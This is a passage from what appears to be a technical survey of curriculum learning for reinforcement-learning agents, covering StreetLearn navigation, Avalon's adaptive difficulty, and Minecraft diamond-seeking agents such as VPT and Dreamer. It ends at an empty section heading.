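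The curriculum had two alternatives. One was to scatter "coins", small random rewards, around the city to encourage exploration. Coins alone didn't help, and Mirowski and colleagues thought this was because the task doesn't benefit from wide exploration. The other was to reward the agent early, as it approached the goal. Early rewards over a large radius helped a lot, because they made the problem much simpler. Mirowski and colleagues still preferred the curriculum for large areas, because an agent given early rewards might simply follow the rising rewards to the goal and never learn to read the goal's description. That is a real risk with this agent, because its network receives the previous reward as an input.

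They kept some early reward within 200 m of the goal. If $d_t$ is the distance to the goal in metres and $r^g$ is the reward for reaching it, the agent receives

$$r_t = \max\left(0, \min\left(1, \frac{200 - d_t}{100}\right)\right) \times r^g$$

At 150 m from the goal, the agent gets half of the goal's reward. It can collect these partial rewards only once per panorama and only while getting closer, which stops it from circling the goal to collect more. Although they are available only near the goal, they add up to about 4.5 times the goal's reward on a straight approach with a panorama every 10 m. The published scores exclude them and count only goals reached.

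### Results

The trained agent's scores are compared with two baselines. The lower one is a random walk that goes straight, turns when it is blocked, and usually turns at intersections. The upper one, the oracle, computes the shortest path from the full graph. The trained agent scored between the two. The number of steps it took to reach a goal grew in proportion to the straight-line distance, whereas the random walk's steps in the corridor example grow with the square of the distance. Mirowski and colleagues also trained an agent without telling it the goal. It learned to run in widening circles and scored poorly, so an efficient search pattern can't explain the main result.

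Mirowski, Banki-Horvath and colleagues (2019), in *The StreetLearn Environment and Dataset*, released a public version covering parts of New York and Pittsburgh. They reported the average reward per episode over five training runs:

| Region | Oracle | Agent trained there only | Agent trained on five regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street, New York | 809 | 782 | 745 |
| Union Square, New York | 750 | 721 | 681 |
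| Hudson River, New York | 721 | 615 | 621 |
| CMU, Pittsburgh | 755 | 473 | 313 |
| Allegheny, Pittsburgh | 760 | 669 | 571 |
| South Shore, Pittsburgh | 737 | 1 | not included |

The agents trained on a single New York region earned 85–97% of the oracle's reward. In South Shore the agent failed completely, probably because the curriculum measured distance in straight lines, and South Shore has steep hills and a river. A goal 500 m from the top of Duquesne Hill may be on the other bank, several kilometres away by road, so the "easy" phase was probably not easy. *GLST* (Liang, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem when training a four-legged robot in simulated mazes and other terrain. It builds a graph of the places the robot can reach and chooses goals by path length.

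To test held-out goals, Mirowski and colleagues divided the map into squares and set no goals in a quarter of the possible places during training. The agent could still pass through those places, so the test measures how well it reaches new destinations in a familiar city. They froze the policy after a billion training steps. In the 2018 experiments, the agent's score on held-out goals depended heavily on the size of the squares. With squares about 250 m wide, it scored 567, compared with 655 on training goals, and missed 11% of the held-out goals. With squares about 1 km wide, it scored 164, compared with 623, and missed 38%. It covered the first half of each journey about as quickly in both cases, so it evidently headed roughly the right way and got lost near the end.

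Mirowski and colleagues blamed the landmark code, because a large held-out square can contain several landmarks that never appeared near a training goal. The 2019 results fit that explanation. With goals given as plain latitude and longitude, the agent scored 605 on the 1 km squares and missed only 2% of the goals. But the 2019 agent also trained on a different version of the dataset, so the change in goal description may not explain the whole difference.

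An agent can't deliver parcels in a city it has never seen, so the transfer test measures how much of its learning is reusable. The agent's network has shared parts for vision and movement, and a separate recurrent part for each region that interprets the goal and stores local knowledge. The researchers trained it on several regions, froze the shared parts, and trained a new local part for Wall Street. In 2018, an agent first trained on four other parts of Manhattan did about as well on Wall Street as one trained on all five regions together, and training on more regions improved transfer. In 2019, two of the four earlier regions were in Pittsburgh, and the agent scored 541, well below the jointly trained agent's 745. The reason may just be that Pittsburgh is worse preparation for Wall Street than other parts of Manhattan are.

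### When to extend the distance

A fixed schedule is the simplest rule, and even a crude one can make training work when it would otherwise fail. In *Mapless Navigation*, Jung and Shim (2021) trained a simulated drone to fly to nearby points without hitting anything. When training started with the goal 4 m away, the drone needed at least 40 good moves in a row and didn't reach the goal within the 200-step limit. It learned to end the episode by flying into an obstacle. Training converged when the goal was 2 m away for the first 500 episodes, then 3 m and 4 m away until episode 1,500.

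Jung and Shim describe the crashing as a way to end the episode. But under their published reward, a drone that crashes loses 100 points, while one that hovers around its starting point loses almost nothing, because the reward for each move is the change in its distance from the goal. So the policy seems more likely to have failed to learn than to have found a loophole.

A schedule based on training time requires researchers to guess in advance how fast the agent will learn. In South Shore, such a schedule would have kept increasing the distance to the goals even though the agent was reaching almost none of them. If the distance had increased only after the agent succeeded, the agent would probably still have failed, but it would have stayed at the first distance, and the researchers would have seen where the problem was.

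Bruce, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2018) used such a rule in *Learning Deployable Navigation Policies at Kilometer Scale from a Single Traversal*. They drove a robot around a university campus once and turned the recording into a graph of 2,099 places a metre apart. The agent trained by trial and error in this graph, choosing its own route through the recorded images, with no further contact with the campus. The curriculum had 100 levels, with journeys of up to about 5 m in the first and up to 403 m in the last. The agent moved up a level whenever it succeeded 80% of the time.

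Each level also included all the shorter journeys, which made the 80% threshold easier to meet. The shortest paths in the graph average 153 m, with a standard deviation of 81 m. If their lengths are roughly normally distributed, about a fifth are longer than 220 m, and an agent could pass the last levels while failing on all of those. The physical robot was tested on only eleven routes, all between 49 m and 184 m long, so its results don't show whether this happened. It reached the goal in ten of the eleven trials, with a person carrying out the policy's chosen actions. It failed on a route at the edge of the campus that few shortest paths use. Sun glare and shadows probably contributed, but Bruce and colleagues also suggest changing the curriculum so that it covers the graph evenly.

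Some rules can also make the task easier again. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prepare to Turn*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run through a series of goals without stopping at each one. Their rule widens the range of goals when the recent success rate is above 80%, narrows it when the rate falls below 20%, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The range starts with goals 2–2.5 m apart in a straight line and can widen until they are up to 5 m apart and the robot may have to turn in any direction. Because the threshold for narrowing is so low, the task gets easier only when the policy has more or less collapsed, and a robot that succeeds 30% of the time keeps training on the same range. A robot trained on the hardest range from the start mostly fell or got stuck before the first goal, and its success rate was close to zero.

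A curriculum can also keep the goal fixed and move the start, as in the corridor example. *Robotic Learning in your Backyard* (Zhou, Sinavski and Polydoros, 2024) did this in a simulator made from a video of a garden. The camera started close to a red egg, and its starting point moved further away as the agent became consistent at finding the egg. In this case the agent could learn without the curriculum, but it took significantly longer. Other researchers apply similar rules to the roughness of the ground under walking robots, or adjust the difficulty of each task separately.

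### Reading a learning curve when the goal moves

Under a distance curriculum, the usual learning curve of success or reward against environment steps can be a badly misleading measure of progress. For example, an agent might reach 90% of goals within 500 m and 60% of goals between 500 m and 1 km. If the maximum distance doubles from 500 m to 1 km and the goals are spread evenly over the area, three quarters of them now lie in the outer ring. The success rate falls from 90% to 67.5%, although the policy hasn't changed. If the curriculum moves the agent to longer distances whenever it reaches 80% success, the curve hardly moves even as the agent improves. An agent practising 50 m journeys and one practising 300 m journeys may both succeed about 80% of the time, and only the curriculum level tells them apart.

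Making the reward proportional to the journey's length corrects for some of this. Mirowski and colleagues point out that if the agent is equally good at reaching near and far goals, its reward per episode should plateau as the goals get further away. A flat reward curve in the second phase is therefore a good sign, because the agent is earning the same reward on harder journeys.

Even a perfect agent's line would slope down a little. The reward is proportional to the whole distance to the goal, but the agent only has to get within 100 m of it. On a straight 500 m journey it earns 50 panoramas' worth of reward for 40 moves, or 1.25 per move, while on a 5 km journey it earns 500 for 490, or 1.02. The agent also loses more when an episode ends partway through a long journey, because it gets no goal reward for an unfinished one.

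Bruce and colleagues plotted the length of the shortest path for each journey the agent completed, counting failures as zero. This curve rises both when the agent succeeds more often and when it succeeds at longer distances, so 80% success on 150 m journeys looks the same as 40% success on 300 m journeys.

If the curriculum responds to success, none of these curves compares two agents fairly, because the better agent faces harder tasks. A fair comparison requires freezing both policies and giving them the same test, as You et al. did with 4,096 goal sequences per task. The test also has to include a range of distances, because an agent that is improving steadily on short journeys may score zero for a long time on a test of only the longest ones.

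The results of Liang and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters. They trained their robot on paths of 4–10 m and tested it on chains of five goals in a maze. It completed 79.2% of the chains when each goal was up to 15 m away by the shortest path, and 64.6% when the limit was 20 m. The best competing method completed 64.2% and 50.3%. If one group had tested the new method at 20 m and another the best competing one at 15 m, the two would have seemed equally good.

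## Avalon: difficulty that follows success

StreetLearn's curriculum moved on at set times. Avalon, a 3D survival game that the company Generally Intelligent built as a benchmark, instead raises or lowers the difficulty of each task after every attempt, depending on whether the agent succeeded. When Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) ran one learning algorithm without this curriculum, its agent learned essentially nothing.

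### Twenty tasks with one reward

The agent lives on an island, where it has to find food and avoid being killed. Its energy rises when it eats and drops when a predator attacks it or it falls too far. The reward at each step is the change in energy, minus small penalties for time and movement. All 20 tasks use the same reward, physics and controls, and differ only in their worlds. In a *climb* world the food is at the top of a cliff, in a *jump* world it is across a chasm, and in a *bridge* world the agent has to lay a log over the gap. The agent gets no reward for climbing or jumping, so the reward is effectively sparse.

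The controls make an agent unlikely to succeed by acting at random. The agent receives a 96 × 96 colour image with the depth of each pixel, plus information about its body. It outputs 21 numbers that correspond to the movements of a person wearing a virtual-reality headset and holding two controllers. To eat an apple, the agent has to grasp the apple and bring it within half a metre of its head. To climb, it has to reach up, grip the cliff, pull its hand down, and repeat with the other hand.

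Sixteen of the tasks are basic, with one piece of food and at most one obstacle. The other four are compositional, meaning the agent has to use several skills in one world. The world generator can put a ring of cliff around the food and a ring of chasm around the cliff, so the agent has to jump and then climb. *Navigate* can have up to four obstacles in a row. *Find* also hides the food from the starting point, *gather* has several pieces of fruit, and *survive* adds prey and predators.

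Each world's difficulty is a number between 0 and 1, which the generator uses to set details such as the width of a chasm or the type of predator. Agents never train on the same world twice. The test consists of 1,000 fixed worlds, 50 per task. A fifth of each task's worlds have difficulty 1, and most of the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

In each test world, the raw score is

$$S = \max\left(0,\; E_f - E_0 + 0.0001 \times T\right)$$

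where $E_0 = 1$ is the starting energy, $E_f$ is the final energy and $T$ is the number of steps left when the episode ends. An apple adds 1 to the energy. Most basic tasks have a limit of five minutes, or 3,000 steps, so the bonus for speed is at most 0.3 and the score mainly depends on whether the agent ate. Albrecht and colleagues then rescale the scores so that a random agent gets 0 and the average human gets 1.

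The human average comes from 32 people who played the test worlds in virtual reality for about 215 hours, with at least five players per world. They ate something in 84% of the recorded episodes, so a score of 1 doesn't mean perfect play. Players could restart a world if they failed or got stuck, and the abandoned attempts didn't count, which probably made the human average somewhat too high.

### Where the difficulty settles

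For each task, the curriculum keeps a maximum difficulty $d$, which starts at 0. It draws the difficulty of the next level from the uniform distribution $U[0, d]$. If the agent eats all the food before time runs out, $d$ rises by a fixed amount $H$, and otherwise it falls by $H$.

This rule has an equilibrium, which Albrecht and colleagues don't discuss. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the current policy succeeds at difficulty $x$. Its average success rate on the levels it meets is

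$$P(d) = \frac{1}{d}\int_0^d p(x)\,dx$$

After each episode $d$ rises by $H$ with probability $P(d)$ and falls by $H$ with probability $1 - P(d)$, so the expected change is

$$H\,P(d) - H\,\big(1 - P(d)\big) = H\,\big(2P(d) - 1\big)$$

This is zero when $P(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The maximum difficulty grows while the agent succeeds more than half the time and shrinks when it succeeds less often than that. If the agent does worse on harder levels, $P(d)$ decreases as $d$ increases, so the maximum difficulty settles where average success over the whole range is one half.

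Success on the hardest levels in the range is then well below one half. Suppose $p(x) = \max(0,\, 1 - 2x)$, so the agent always succeeds at difficulty 0 and never succeeds at 0.5 or above. For $d$ up to 0.5, the average is $P(d) = 1 - d$, which reaches one half at $d = 0.5$. Above that, $P(d) = 1/(4d)$, which is less than one half, so $d$ falls back. The agent trains on levels up to difficulty 0.5 and never solves the hardest ones. An agent with a sharper limit would waste even more time. If it solved everything below 0.3 and nothing above, $d$ would settle at 0.6, and the agent could not solve half of its training levels.

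A designer can change this by making $d$ fall further after a failure than it rises after a success. If $d$ rises by $a$ and falls by $b$, it settles where $P(d) = b/(a+b)$. With $b$ four times as large as $a$, the agent succeeds 80% of the time. In the example with $p(x) = \max(0,\, 1 - 2x)$, $d$ would then settle at 0.2. The agent would solve the hardest levels 60% of the time and would get fewer levels that challenge it.

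The rule can't help with a task whose easiest version is too hard. If the agent succeeds less than half the time at difficulty 0, $d$ stays close to 0. This may be what happened in *throw*, where even at the lowest difficulty the agent has to kill an animal with a rock before it can eat. Every algorithm that Albrecht and colleagues tested scored 0.000 on it.

They tested three algorithms: PPO, IMPALA (which learns from many copies of the environment at once) and DreamerV2, a predecessor of the DreamerV3 agent in the tandem experiments. Each had its own value of $H$. To go from 0 to full difficulty, an agent needs $1/H$ more successes than failures:

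| Algorithm | $H$ | Net successes to reach full difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0003 | 3,334 |
| DreamerV2 | 0.0006 | 1,667 |
| IMPALA | 0.005 | 200 |

These numbers apply separately to each task in each of the parallel processes that generate worlds, because each process keeps its own record of $d$. Suppose 16 processes share a training run of 50 million steps on the 16 basic tasks. To reach full difficulty on every task in every process, a PPO agent that never failed would have to finish each level in about 59 steps, or six seconds of game time. An IMPALA agent would have about 977 steps per level. With that many processes, a PPO agent would reach few of the hardest levels however good it was, so a comparison with IMPALA partly measures the effect of PPO's slower curriculum.

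A faster curriculum is also noisier. In the same example, random runs of success and failure would make $d$ vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.035 for IMPALA's $H$ and 0.009 for PPO's.

### Training without the curriculum

After 50 million steps with the curriculum, IMPALA averaged 0.203 across all 20 tasks. When Albrecht and colleagues drew training worlds uniformly at random instead, it averaged 0.000. Even in *eat*, where the food is right in front of the agent, the score fell from 0.716 to 0.001.

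They explain that a beginner almost never gets a reward in randomly drawn worlds. If tasks are equally common and difficulty is uniform between 0 and 1, only one level in 320 is an *eat* level with a difficulty below 0.05. With the curriculum, one level in 16 is an *eat* level of the easiest kind at the start of training, so the agent has many more chances to bring fruit to its mouth by accident. It needs that skill in every other task.

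This is strong evidence that IMPALA needs easy levels early on. It is much weaker evidence that difficulty has to follow success, because the comparison removed both the easy start and the adjustment. A fixed schedule like StreetLearn's might have worked just as well, and so might a mixture that always included plenty of easy levels. Albrecht and colleagues also ran the comparison with only one algorithm and for only 50 million steps. PPO or DreamerV2 might have learned something without the curriculum, and IMPALA, which scored zero, might have started learning later.

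More training with the curriculum helped only a little. After 500 million steps IMPALA scored 0.228, which Albrecht and colleagues take as a sign that it had more or less converged. Some tasks improved more than the average, with *climb* rising from 0.229 to 0.332 and *hunt* from 0.071 to 0.129. A slow curriculum is unlikely to have caused the plateau, because IMPALA needs so few net successes to reach full difficulty.

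It is harder to tell whether these scores measure the agent or the curriculum. The test worlds are fixed, so the scores allow a fair comparison of finished policies. But a learning algorithm's score also depends on the curriculum and on $H$. Albrecht and colleagues encourage other researchers to try different training procedures, and if two groups do this and report different scores, the higher score may come from a better curriculum.

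As with a distance curriculum, the success rate in training is a poor guide to test performance. The agent in the example succeeds on half of its training levels, but it would succeed in only about 20% of the test worlds, about 60% of which would be harder than any it had trained on.

### Combinations and transfer

Albrecht and colleagues trained agents in four ways: on the 16 basic tasks, on all 20 tasks, on only the four compositional tasks, and on one basic task at a time. The first of these tests whether an agent can combine skills that it has only practised separately. IMPALA's scores after 50 million steps include the following:

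| Test task | Trained on 16 basic tasks | Trained on all 20 | Trained on 4 compositional | Trained on the test task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eat* | 0.716 | 0.657 | 0.236 | 0.751 |
| *Climb* | 0.229 | 0.144 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| *Avoid* | 0.603 | 0.326 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| *Scramble* | 0.467 | 0.252 | 0.006 | 0.630 |
| *Hunt* | 0.071 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.250 |
| Average of compositional tasks | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.002 | – |

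The agents did very badly on the compositional tasks. The best average was 0.042, from the run of 500 million steps, while people did nearly as well on most of these tasks as on the basic ones. The agents' scores don't show whether they can combine skills, because an agent with weak basic skills would score low either way. An agent that gets past each obstacle a quarter of the time, independently, will get past two in a row 6% of the time and four in a row 0.4% of the time. IMPALA averaged 0.247 on the basic tasks and 0.012 on *navigate*, so weak basic skills could account for most of the failure. Testing whether agents can combine skills would require an agent that is already reliable at each of them.

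The agent that trained only on compositional tasks scored 0.002 on them, less than a tenth of the score of the agent that had never seen them. Albrecht and colleagues suspect that these tasks were too hard for the agent to make progress. If it failed more than half the time even at difficulty 0, the curriculum could not make the tasks any easier.

Training on many basic tasks helped with most of the individual ones. On nine of the 16, the agent trained only on that task scored zero. The agent trained on all 16 did better on eight of those nine (all except *throw*), even though it divided its 50 million steps among the tasks and so practiced each one much less. Albrecht and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' shared structure. An agent in a *climb* world gets no reward until it can both climb and eat, but it can learn to eat separately in the *eat* levels, so the mixture of tasks acts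 as another curriculum.

However, the single-task agents did better on *scramble*, where the agent crosses rough terrain, and much better on *hunt*. They had about 16 times as much practice on those tasks, so their better results don't show that the other tasks interfered with learning. A fairer test would give both kinds of agent the same number of steps on the task being compared.

### Opening doors by jumping

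In *open*, the food is behind a door, which may have a latch the agent has to lift. Albrecht and colleagues saw agents grab the latch and jump, so that the whole body pulled the hand up. They write that these agents opened doors reliably "without necessarily understanding doors".

Whether this counts as simulator exploitation is debatable. A person could lift a real latch this way too, but it would be awkward and tiring, whereas the simulator barely penalises movement. The trick doesn't show in the score, which depends on the food and not on how the agent reached it. The researchers found it by observing the agents' behaviour. A test that compared the agents' actions with recordings of human players would mark the jump as an error even though the door opened.

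Some worlds don't require the skill their task is named after. At the lowest difficulty, the agent can simply walk through the door in *open*, and the blocks in *stack* are already in place. In easy *bridge* levels, the log sometimes already lies across the chasm. IMPALA scored 0.097, 0.130 and 0.076 on these three tasks, and an agent could earn that much from the easiest worlds alone. To learn whether the agents can stack blocks or build bridges, one would have to look at the scores by difficulty or watch the agents play.

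### Later results on Avalon

Avalon doesn't seem to have become a common test. An outside group, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023), used it in *Semantic HELM* to test an agent with a memory made of words. Their system matches each image with the most similar words and passes them to a language model, whose internal state serves as the agent's record of the episode. They kept Avalon's difficulty curriculum and trained for 10 million steps. The agent scored 0.155 and a PPO agent with no memory scored 0.146, but the difference was not statistically significant.

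They then trained the PPO agent for 50 million steps, and it scored 0.200. Albrecht and colleagues had reported 0.165 for PPO after the same number of steps, compared with 0.199 for DreamerV2 and 0.203 for IMPALA. The new PPO score is about level with the other two, so the original ranking of the algorithms was fragile. Paischer and colleagues had searched over several learning rates, which may explain the improvement.

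They conclude that Avalon's tasks don't require memory. This is plausible for most of the basic tasks, where the agent can see the food from its starting point by turning around. It is less certain for *find* and *gather*, where the agent may have to search a large island. No agent has done well on those tasks, so it is too early to say whether one could without memory.

Imbue (formerly Generally Intelligent) reports in a later note on its 2022 page about the benchmark, *Avalon*, that well-tuned PPO agents did reasonably well on the more basic tasks but most reinforcement learning algorithms struggled with the compositional ones. These results led the company towards agents that reason more explicitly, and it now concentrates on text-based environments such as code editors and web browsers. It doesn't expect to add many significant features to Avalon.

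### Worlds that change in response to failure

Avalon's curriculum adjusts one number per task. It can widen a chasm after a success, but it can't respond to how an agent failed. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this. Its agent looks for objects in simulated houses from ProcTHOR, a program that generates rooms and furniture. Avalon's random worlds were too hard for a beginner, but Yeo and colleagues worry that many random houses are too easy to teach the agent anything.

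Yeo and colleagues' system starts with an overhead picture of the agent's path. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges whether the agent succeeded, lists problems such as passing too close to furniture, and suggests what kind of change would make the agent practise its weak point. The model then chooses a piece of furniture and proposes how far to move and turn it. A separate program slides the object towards its new position and stops it before it hits anything. The model uses the result to propose the next change. Because language models often misjudge space, Yeo and colleagues also tried having the model check whether each change had the intended effect and revise those that didn't.

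In one example, the system narrowed the passages through a room. Yeo and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. They did not train an agent on the altered houses or compare the system with simpler methods, so there is no evidence yet that it improves learning. The agent in the demonstration had learned by imitating recorded shortest paths, and its policy stayed the same throughout.

The stated goal is to choose environment changes that most improve the agent's performance in held-out houses, but in practice the language model searches for the solvable house in which the agent would earn the least reward. These criteria may be similar for an agent that is already competent. But an agent trained on sparse rewards learns nothing from a house in which it always fails, even if a better agent could succeed there.

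Other methods choose environments by regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in an environment and the agent's own return. This rules out impossible worlds, because even the best possible agent fails in them. Yeo and colleagues cite a 2024 system called ADD that uses regret to steer a diffusion model, a kind of image-generating network, towards worlds that are hard but learnable. True regret is usually unknown, so these methods estimate it. Regret can also favour worlds that are solvable but too hard for the agent at present. In the example with $p(x) = \max(0,\, 1 - 2x)$, if every level is solvable and a success gives a return of 1, regret is highest at difficulties of 0.5 and above, where the agent never succeeds. A curriculum can avoid this by favouring tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, as one for Minecraft does.

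Language models can also write whole environments. OMNI-EPIC, another 2024 system that Yeo and colleagues describe, has a model write the code for a world and its reward. Eurekaverse uses a model to design obstacle courses for a four-legged robot as the robot improves. This removes the limits of a fixed generator like Avalon's, but it makes scores harder to compare. A difficulty of 0.5 in Avalon means the same thing for every agent, while two agents trained in worlds written in response to their own failures may share no training worlds.

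## Minecraft diamonds: own experience against recorded play

Several groups have trained agents to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, using very different mixtures of recorded human play and the agent's own experience. In the Avalon experiments, by contrast, the algorithms all had the same tasks and the same kind of experience. Minecraft is a game set in a procedurally generated world of one-metre blocks, which players break, collect and turn into tools. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or around 24,000 actions at 20 a second.

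### The chain of prerequisites

Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine them. The player first hits a tree to collect logs, and turns them into planks, sticks and a crafting table. At the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. The player uses the stone to make a furnace and a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player then smelts the ore into ingots in the furnace, makes the iron pickaxe, and searches for diamonds.

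An agent that acts at random almost never collects a log, the first step toward a diamond. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya et al., 2022) notes that collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the agent is already facing the tree. If the agent attacks with probability one half at each time step, it has a 1 in $2^{60}$ chance of attacking 60 times in a row. The average wait for such a run is about $2^{61}$ time steps, or 3.7 billion years of play.

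Even a competent agent often fails to get a diamond, because its chances of completing each step multiply, as they do with Avalon's rows of obstacles. An agent that completes each of 12 steps 90% of the time gets a diamond in 28% of episodes. At 70% per step, it gets one in 1.4% of episodes.

Researchers therefore usually reward agents for the items they obtain along the way. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019) gives 1 point for the first log, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. An agent that obtains every rewarded item except the diamond scores 547.

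### MineRL: eight million steps

The MineRL competitions tested how well an algorithm could perform with human recordings and very little practice of its own. The organisers released more than 800 hours of human play, or over 60 million recorded steps, covering the diamond task and six related ones. An entrant's algorithm could use these recordings and up to 8 million environment steps of its own, about 110 hours of play. The agent received a 64 × 64 image and a list of its items, and could craft a tool with a single action instead of using the game's menus. Episodes lasted up to 15 minutes.

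In the final round, entrants submitted only their training code. The organisers trained each agent from random weights in a version of the game that the entrants had not seen, with new textures and altered actions. They also deleted any submitted file larger than 4 MB, in case it contained a trained network. Nobody obtained a diamond in 2019, although the best team got within a step or two of one (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020, *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*).

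That year's ranking allows a rough comparison of learning methods under the same rules. The winner combined recordings of human play with practice and averaged 61.61 points per episode. The second-placed team used only recordings and scored 42.41, while the ninth used no human data and scored 7.87. With so little practice allowed, recordings seem to have helped much more than experience, though some of the gap may reflect the teams' skill.

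Many of the 2019 teams used their knowledge of Minecraft to simplify the agent's actions. To prevent this in 2020, the organisers encoded the actions and the inventory as lists of 64 numbers with no readable meaning (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021, *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*). Several teams responded by grouping the recorded human actions into clusters and having the agent choose a cluster. One team found that some rare but important actions disappeared when there were too few clusters.

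No team found a diamond in 2020 either. The organisers later disqualified the winner for breaking the rules, which left a best score of 39.55. In *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022), Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues report a best score of 76.97 in 2021 under similar restrictions, again without a diamond. An agent that made a furnace and a stone pickaxe in every episode but got no further would have scored 99.

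A new track in 2021 allowed unlimited training and hand-written rules. The winning team chose 20 useful actions by hand, designed a more detailed reward, and trained an agent with PPO for 2.5 billion frames, over 300 times the limit in the main track. The agent obtained 21 diamonds in 100 episodes and scored 645.55, compared with the team's 22.97 in the main track.

Kanervisto and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to crafting steps that happen only once per episode. To make a wooden pickaxe, the agent must place the crafting table, look at it and choose one particular action. Once it succeeds, it gets no more useful practice at this step until the next episode. A programmer can write the step as a simple rule, whereas finding and chopping a tree is easier to learn than to program.

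### Video PreTraining: imitation, then practice

OpenAI's VPT agent played with a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and crafted by dragging items around in the game's menus. Baker and colleagues wanted it to learn from ordinary online videos, which don't record the player's key presses, so they first paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions. They then trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. Inferring an action this way is much easier than deciding what to do next, and the curiosity module in the maze experiments used the same kind of prediction to learn its features. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly on held-out recordings.

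They used the network to label about 70,000 hours of video and trained a policy to imitate the labelled actions. The policy learned to chop trees and craft planks, but it averaged only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44. Early versions often did nothing in more than 95% of frames, while people did nothing in 35%, so the researchers removed idle frames from the training data.

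Next, they trained the policy on videos of the start of the game, and then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for 15 kinds of item leading to a diamond pickaxe. The agent practised in ten-minute episodes for a total of 16.8 billion frames, or about 27 years of game time. By the end, it collected diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for people with the same goal were 15% and 12%.

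In the control experiments, agents learned more if they had first been trained on the recordings. An agent that started reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from the general imitator learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt iron. Only the policy with the extra training on early-game videos reached diamonds.

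That policy also needed a penalty for moving too far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. Without the penalty, it never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think it forgot how to perform the later steps before it could earn rewards for them. In this system, imitation mainly guided exploration, by making the agent try things that people do instead of pressing keys at random.

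Prediction error on recordings was not a reliable measure of how well the agent played. The imitator's error on the contractors' recordings, which it had not trained on, began to rise after seven passes through the video data, but its play did not get worse. Of three networks of different sizes, the smallest had the highest error on web videos but played best before further training. After all three trained on recordings of contractors building houses, the largest played best.

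### DreamerV3: learning from its own play

DreamerV3, the agent from the tandem experiments with world models, used no human recordings. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained it with the same settings they used for more than 150 other tasks. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

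The agent plays 64 copies of the game at once with its current policy and stores the experience in a replay buffer. It then trains its world model on stored sequences. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code, and a recurrent network keeps a running summary of what has happened. From this summary, the model predicts the next code before it receives the next image. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue. It must also reconstruct the image from the code, which keeps it from discarding details that are hard to predict.

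The policy trains entirely on the model's predictions. Starting from a stored situation, it picks an action, the model predicts what follows, and the policy picks again, for 15 steps. That is less than a second of play, so a second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that lie beyond it. A simple version of the resulting estimate is

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{14} \gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k} + \gamma^{15}\, V(\hat{s}_{t+15})$$

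where $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{s}$ are the predicted rewards and states and $V$ is the critic's estimate. DreamerV3 uses a weighted average of such estimates over different numbers of steps. It makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher return than the critic expected, and a small bonus for randomness keeps it exploring. The updated policy then plays the real game again.

In tests on 14 tasks, DreamerV3's performance depended more on learning to reconstruct observations than on learning from rewards and values. This may explain why the method works when rewards are rare, since it can learn from every frame, including those from episodes in which it earns no reward.

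In Minecraft, the agent received 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, and small rewards or penalties for changes in health. Like the MineRL agents, it saw a 64 × 64 image and its inventory, and could craft an item with a single action. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks easier to break, because a policy that chooses its actions partly at random is unlikely to hold a key down for long.

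Within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time, DreamerV3 had found at least one diamond in each of its ten training runs. None of the three other algorithms tested found any, although some made iron pickaxes. But by the end, DreamerV3 was getting a diamond in only 0.4% of its 30-minute episodes. Every run could still include a success because each contained thousands of episodes, and an agent that succeeds 0.4% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

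### Dreamer 4: practising inside recordings

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds without playing the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it this way because letting a half-trained policy act in the real world, for example on a physical robot, is often impractical. According to the project's web page, Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from offline data.

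*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey first published in 2024 and since extended, describes three stages in Dreamer 4's training. In the first, Dreamer 4 learns a world model from 2,500 hours of the VPT contractors' play, including their keyboard and mouse actions. One part of the model compresses each image. Another part, a diffusion model, gradually removes noise to predict how the compressed images will change in response to actions.

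In the second stage, the policy learns to imitate the recorded players. In the third, it is trained inside the world model, with a critic as in DreamerV3. The rewards come from networks trained on the recordings to recognise success at particular tasks. The policy's own behaviour therefore produces its training data, as in online learning, but the responses to its actions come from a model that no longer receives new experience.

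The tandem experiments showed that a policy trained this way can go wrong, because nothing corrects the model's mistakes. The survey attributes Dreamer 4's success to a more powerful model and a large, varied dataset. Starting from imitation probably also helps, because the policy then begins practicing in situations the recordings cover.

The researchers tested the finished policy in the real game, in randomly generated worlds, for 60 minutes at a time. It started with an empty inventory, its only view of the game was the screen, and it crafted items through the menus with a mouse and keyboard. A fixed sequence of prompts specified each task on the way to a diamond.

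### A curriculum that follows learning progress

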